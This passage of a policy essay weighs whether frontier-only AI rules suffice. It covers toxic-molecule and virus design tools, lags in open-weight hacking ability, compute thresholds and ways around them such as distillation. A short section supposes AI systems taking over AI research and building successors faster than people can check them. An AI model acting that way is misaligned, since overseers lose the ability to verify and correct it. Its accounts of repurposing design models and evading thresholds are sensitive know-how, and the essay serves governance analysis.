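This supports the critics, but not completely. Some resellers may have been selling access to frontier models, and the open models may have been large and recent. Martin reported no breakdown. Still, most of the damage evidently did not depend on abilities that only the newest models have. Organisations had left old weaknesses unrepaired, and AI made it easier to look for them.

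### Toxic molecules and designed viruses

Narrow tools that could help design chemical or biological weapons are the most serious challenge to the idea that the gravest dangers come from frontier models. Such weapons could be catastrophic in the Declaration's sense, whereas fraud and ordinary hacking are not.

Anderljung and colleagues had cited the drug-discovery system that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules. Urbina and colleagues, who built it, described the episode in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). The system normally penalised toxicity because it was designed to find medicines. As a thought experiment, the researchers made it reward toxicity instead, and it produced the list in less than six hours on an ordinary server. They made none of the molecules. Predictions of toxicity can be wrong, and anyone using the list would still have to do all the practical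 work of producing and handling a weapon.

Biological tools have advanced since. In March 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that such tools could design fairly simple things, such as toxins, but not a new virus. That September, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that they had used models trained on DNA to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. Some of these viruses worked in the laboratory. The researchers started from a known virus, and the models' developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. The result was far from a weapon, but it meant that part of the Academies' assessment was out of date within six months.

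The first AI model to design a working viral genome was a narrow one, not a leading chatbot. This counts against a simple version of the claim that new risks appear first at the frontier. Puri adds that someone who used AI to design a deadly pathogen might need very little computing power, so a measure of scale could miss the danger entirely.

The evidence does not show that a narrow tool could cause a catastrophe by itself. A design is only useful to someone who can build it, and the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial mostly failed at basic laboratory work. Narrow tools therefore mainly help skilled people, unless a general-purpose model operates the tools for everyone else, as the UK government suggested in 2023.

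### How quickly do capabilities spread?

Models outside the frontier can still be large. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). That is more than 90 times Puri's limit for a small model. A capability can therefore spread to large open-weight models, which need expensive computers, well before it reaches models small enough to run on a laptop.

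In July 2026, AISI estimated that large open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. It matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that had performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks it matched only Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

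AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The figures apply only to hacking, and AISI warned that they did not predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K3 provided an early test of that. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it less than four months earlier. On average, Kimi K3 reached only step 17, against 28.5 for the best American models. It also never managed to run arbitrary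 code in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind Chrome, while the best models averaged 20 successes. The gap therefore looks short when measured by an open-weight model's first success, but much longer when measured by reliable success.

By October the leading open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier on an Epoch AI index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that GLM-5.3 scored 160, just below Mythos Preview's 165, while the best closed models had reached 171. They advised caution because some scores came from only a few tests. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is longer than AISI's lower estimate, but the two used different tests, so the difference does not show that the gap has widened.

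The gap in general ability may be shorter. Kimi K3.1 Pro became downloadable on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model first reached its score (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Raschka counted only publicly available models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

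Developers can hold back a particular ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before releasing it. The Next Web reported in October that this lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The change slowed the spread of hacking ability, but the released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33%.

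A model several months behind the frontier can also have abilities that would have been alarming a year earlier. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

It is less clear that this amounts to a disaster. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that even a public release of Mythos Preview in April would have been "more or less fine", since little seemed to change after GLM-5.3 appeared. A wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks followed in October. Lambert largely kept to the argument but was "nervous about it", and doubted that "fine" was the right word for a costly period of repairs. He stayed relatively calm partly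 because an attack needs several things to go right. The Firefox attacks, for example, work only on someone who visits a malicious website.

### How well do the defenders' replies work?

The summit's organisers responded to complaints that it neglected other harms by leaving those harms to other forums. Sunak added that people need not lose sleep over existential risks yet, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they came about. Dividing up the work is a reasonable defence of a two-day meeting, which could not cover everything, but it is a weaker defence of the governments that attended, because it only helps if somebody addresses the other harms. The organisers referred critics to a British policy paper, but Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law, pointed out that it "makes no regulatory changes". The EU's ban on nudification apps began to apply only in December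 2026, more than seven years after DeepNude appeared.

Anderljung and colleagues replied differently about narrow tools, arguing that their makers intend the danger or can foresee it. That fits DeepNude, which had no innocent purpose, but not the drug-discovery system. Urbina and colleagues wrote that they had never thought about misuse until a conference on weapons threats invited them to. Once they considered it, the danger was easy to see, unlike the dangers of a general-purpose model with thousands of possible uses. Foresight also does little once copies are public, because punishing DeepNude's maker in court would not remove the clones.

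The best reply is that tests at the frontier give warning before a capability spreads, and that testing only small models would reveal less. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. In hacking, they had about half a year between Mythos Preview and an open-weight model with nearly the same score. After two models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, the NCSC told organisations on 1 December to reassess their risk and expose less to the internet, as KBY Technologies reported.

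But a warning helps only people who act on it, and the attacks the NCSC described in November exploited weaknesses that organisations could have fixed long before. Testing frontier models also cannot reveal abilities that develop in other models. For example, no evaluation of a leading chatbot would have shown that a model trained on DNA was about to design a working virus.

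## Does the claim justify rules aimed only at the most advanced developers?

Several governments have written into law the idea behind the Bletchley Declaration, that particular risks arise at the frontier. Even if that idea is right, rules for frontier developers alone are justified only if regulators can identify frontier models in advance, the duties they impose reduce the risk, and the savings from exempting smaller developers are worth the danger from their models.

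### Where the rules draw the line

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define levels of risk it would treat as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those levels. The commitments defined frontier AI by capability, in almost the same words as the Declaration. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own levels.

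The Paris summit statement of February 2025, which the UK and US declined to sign, commended the Bletchley and Seoul meetings but did not repeat the Bletchley claim that particular risks arise at the frontier. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 concentrated on spreading AI's benefits, and its declaration did not repeat the claim either, but by then legislators had taken it up.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model matches the most advanced ones if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that its model is less capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these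 duties.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, uses a threshold ten times higher. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. All developers of such models must publish basic information about them and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

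The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), the definitions section of the state's RAISE Act, uses the same compute and revenue tests as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

An earlier New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A start-up that has raised billions but has little revenue could therefore train one of the most capable models in the world and still avoid the fuller duties.

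The US federal government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", an order that Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. Under the order, the government asks companies for access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release, but does not require a licence. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Three federal agencies are to build a classified benchmark to determine which models the order covers.

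The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that a further order and an industry accord followed on 29 September, when the vice president again favoured working with AI companies over regulating them. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the benchmark identifies the most dangerous models or just the most capable ones.

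### What a compute threshold measures

Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate its compute before training begins. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give a rule of thumb that training compute for many language models is about 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens (fragments of text). Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more.

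Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold and about an eleventh of the American one. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on the same tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³, about a fourteenth of the EU threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, so a developer that honestly reported 9 × 10²⁴ might have used more than 10²⁵.

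Training a small model can take more compute than training a larger one if the small model is trained on enough data. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ operations. That is nearly twice the 7.5 × 10²² operations used to train another example, which has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

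A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, published in April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

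A single compute threshold cannot keep matching both of the meanings of "frontier" that Toner and Fist distinguished. A threshold that follows the moving frontier has to rise as developers use more compute, while one that marks a fixed level of danger has to fall, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

### Two ways around the number

A developer can make a capable model with little training compute through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The smaller model gets some of the benefit of the larger one's training without repeating it. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate training data toward the smaller model's total, unless the data are public, but it does not count the compute used to train the larger model.

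Even so, a distilled model can stay far below the threshold. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes a trillion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model to learn from. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10²⁴ operations and brings the total to about 2.7 × 10²⁴, roughly a quarter of the EU threshold. The compute used to train the larger model doesn't change this total.

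An earlier State Senate text of New York's law covered any model distilled from a frontier model. When the governor signed the law in December 2025, it still covered such models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The current definition no longer includes that clause. California's definition includes changes a developer makes to an earlier model, but it does not mention a larger model used only as a teacher.

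A user can also get more from a model by using more compute to run it, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. If each attempt at a task has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 100 give over 99%. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise, as it is with a working cyberattack. The EU, California, New York and Illinois tests do not count compute that customers use after release.

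Regulators also have to trust the compute figures that companies give them. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU and the US under President Biden had relied on companies' own reports of training compute and had no independent technical means of checking them.

### A poor measure of risk or a useful first filter?

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work. One example was Falcon 180B, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. Falcon's 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens imply about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Llama 3 8B, the 8-billion-parameter model in the arithmetic above, used about a fifth as much compute.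 Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had granted part of this two months earlier in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that compute is a crude proxy and should not determine which safeguards a model needs. But more compute tends to bring more capability, and a developer knows how much it will use before training, when there is no model to test. They therefore proposed using compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination.

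This is a good defence when the filter selects a harmless model, because the developer only has to do some tests and paperwork, and in the EU can ask for release from the stricter rules. It is much weaker when the filter misses a dangerous model, because no closer examination follows. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, which helps, but the definitions in the three state laws contain no such power. They also require a model to be "designed for generality of output", which would probably exclude a DNA model like the one that designed working viruses, however much compute its developers used.

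*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, took a position close to Heim and Koessler's. It called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised legislators to make it possible to replace the measure itself as well as the number. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which the report listed among the frontier models of March 2025, shows why. Alibaba said it had trained the underlying 32-billion-parameter model on up to 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is probably well below the EU threshold, and further below the one California adopted that September.

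California did follow part of the advice by requiring its Department of Technology to review the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027 and recommend changes. The legislature also wrote into the law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose "significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might then need further legislation. This is close to Shevlane and colleagues' "near-term" qualifier.

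A government could also define the frontier by capability rather than compute. The definition in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, includes models at the frontier of capability in "general-purpose or specialized domains" and sets no compute threshold. That definition could cover a biological design tool. But somebody has to test a model to learn whether the rules apply, and by then the developer may already have trained or released it.

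### Will weaker models catch up?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) identifies diminishing returns to compute as the long-run problem for frontier-only rules. It models prediction error as *L* = 1070 × *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7, where *C* is effective training compute and 1.7 is error that no amount of compute removes. Multiplying compute by 100 only about halves the rest of the error.

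They then compared a leading developer, whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. At first the leader pulls away. Later its extra spending buys smaller and smaller improvements while these shared gains keep helping the meek developer, so the gap shrinks. The gap peaks after a little over three years under the researchers' main assumptions, or after about ten years with an older estimate of how error falls with compute.

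If Gundlach and colleagues are right, rules that cover only the leaders will miss a growing share of capable models. Their evidence is mixed, though. The best models at a given low price had been catching up with the best models overall, but when the researchers compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed constant or growing.

The model also assumes that developers keep training on the same kind of text. Developers now use methods that can teach models skills beyond imitating people, and the researchers were unsure whether their conclusion would hold for these methods. In their calculations, the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with many steps, which include the cyberattacks where frontier models have the clearest lead. If models did converge, the leading ones would be no less likely to reach a dangerous ability first, but regulating only their developers would be enough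 for a shorter time.

### Do the duties help, and whom?

The state laws mostly require developers to write plans, follow them and report incidents. This could make a company think about dangers before release and let outsiders see when it doesn't follow its plan. But each company writes its own plan, so a company with a weak plan can comply fully. The earlier New York State Senate text would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", whereas SB 53 contains no such ban. There is little evidence so far that these duties reduce risk, partly because California's law has been in force only since January 2026 and the other two have not taken effect.

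Critics suspect that the leading laboratories want frontier rules because the rules protect them from competition. Testing and legal work cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than a new rival. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's plan for frontier legislation "regulatory capture".

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said that the law spared smaller companies and that, without mandatory disclosure, competition might tempt laboratories to cut back their safety work. The law supports the first point, since its fullest duties begin at $500 million in revenue. The second is plausible, but mandatory disclosure also benefits Anthropic. The California Legislature noted that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, so the law cost them less than it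 would cost a competitor that did not.

The evidence that companies gain from weak rules is stronger. Legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster reports that New York cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to owe the fuller duties. Because those duties fall only on large companies, the laws would be a poor way for leading laboratories to crush small rivals.

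### AI that improves AI

Rules aimed only at the leading developers are unusually well suited to the risk that AI systems could take over AI research and build better successors faster than people could check them. This would require a very capable model, many copies of it, and enough chips to train and test new designs. Only the leading developers have all three, so such rules might be enough for this risk even if they are not enough for fraud or hacking.

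The danger from AI models helping to build their successors is no longer remote. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Amodei's plan in November included a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. SB 53 already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using models internally, which matters because this process could begin in a model that is never released to the public.

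The argument is weaker over a longer period. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make a given amount of compute 2.8 times as effective each year. At that rate, training that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 4.6 × 10²⁴ in three years, less than half the EU threshold. Supporters can reply that the leading developers will reach self-improving AI before then, and that the first case is the one that matters. That is a reasonable bet, but it depends on the rules covering every leading developer, and a revenue test may miss some.

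### Rules on uses, and preparing for failure

Governments can also regulate what people do with AI. On 2 December 2026 the EU began to ban AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies to models of any size, so it covers apps like DeepNude that no compute threshold would catch, though it cannot remove existing copies.

EU legislators added this ban in an amendment that also delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing borrowers. Some of those rules will not apply until August 2028. The National Law Review reported that the rules for general-purpose models, including the largest, kept their original timetable. This difference partly supports the open letter's complaint, since the delayed rules cover some of the harms its signatories listed. The frontier claim is a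 reason to add duties for leading developers, but not to postpone protection from other systems.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means that hospitals, companies and governments can withstand an attack or recover from it, whichever model the attacker used. The three researchers expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California Report, so a person can support resilience without opposing thresholds.

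The NCSC's view that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the recent AI-assisted attacks supports their case. But resilience is a poor substitute for prevention when the first failure could be catastrophic. Hospitals can prepare for a new pandemic, but many people could die before a vaccine is ready.
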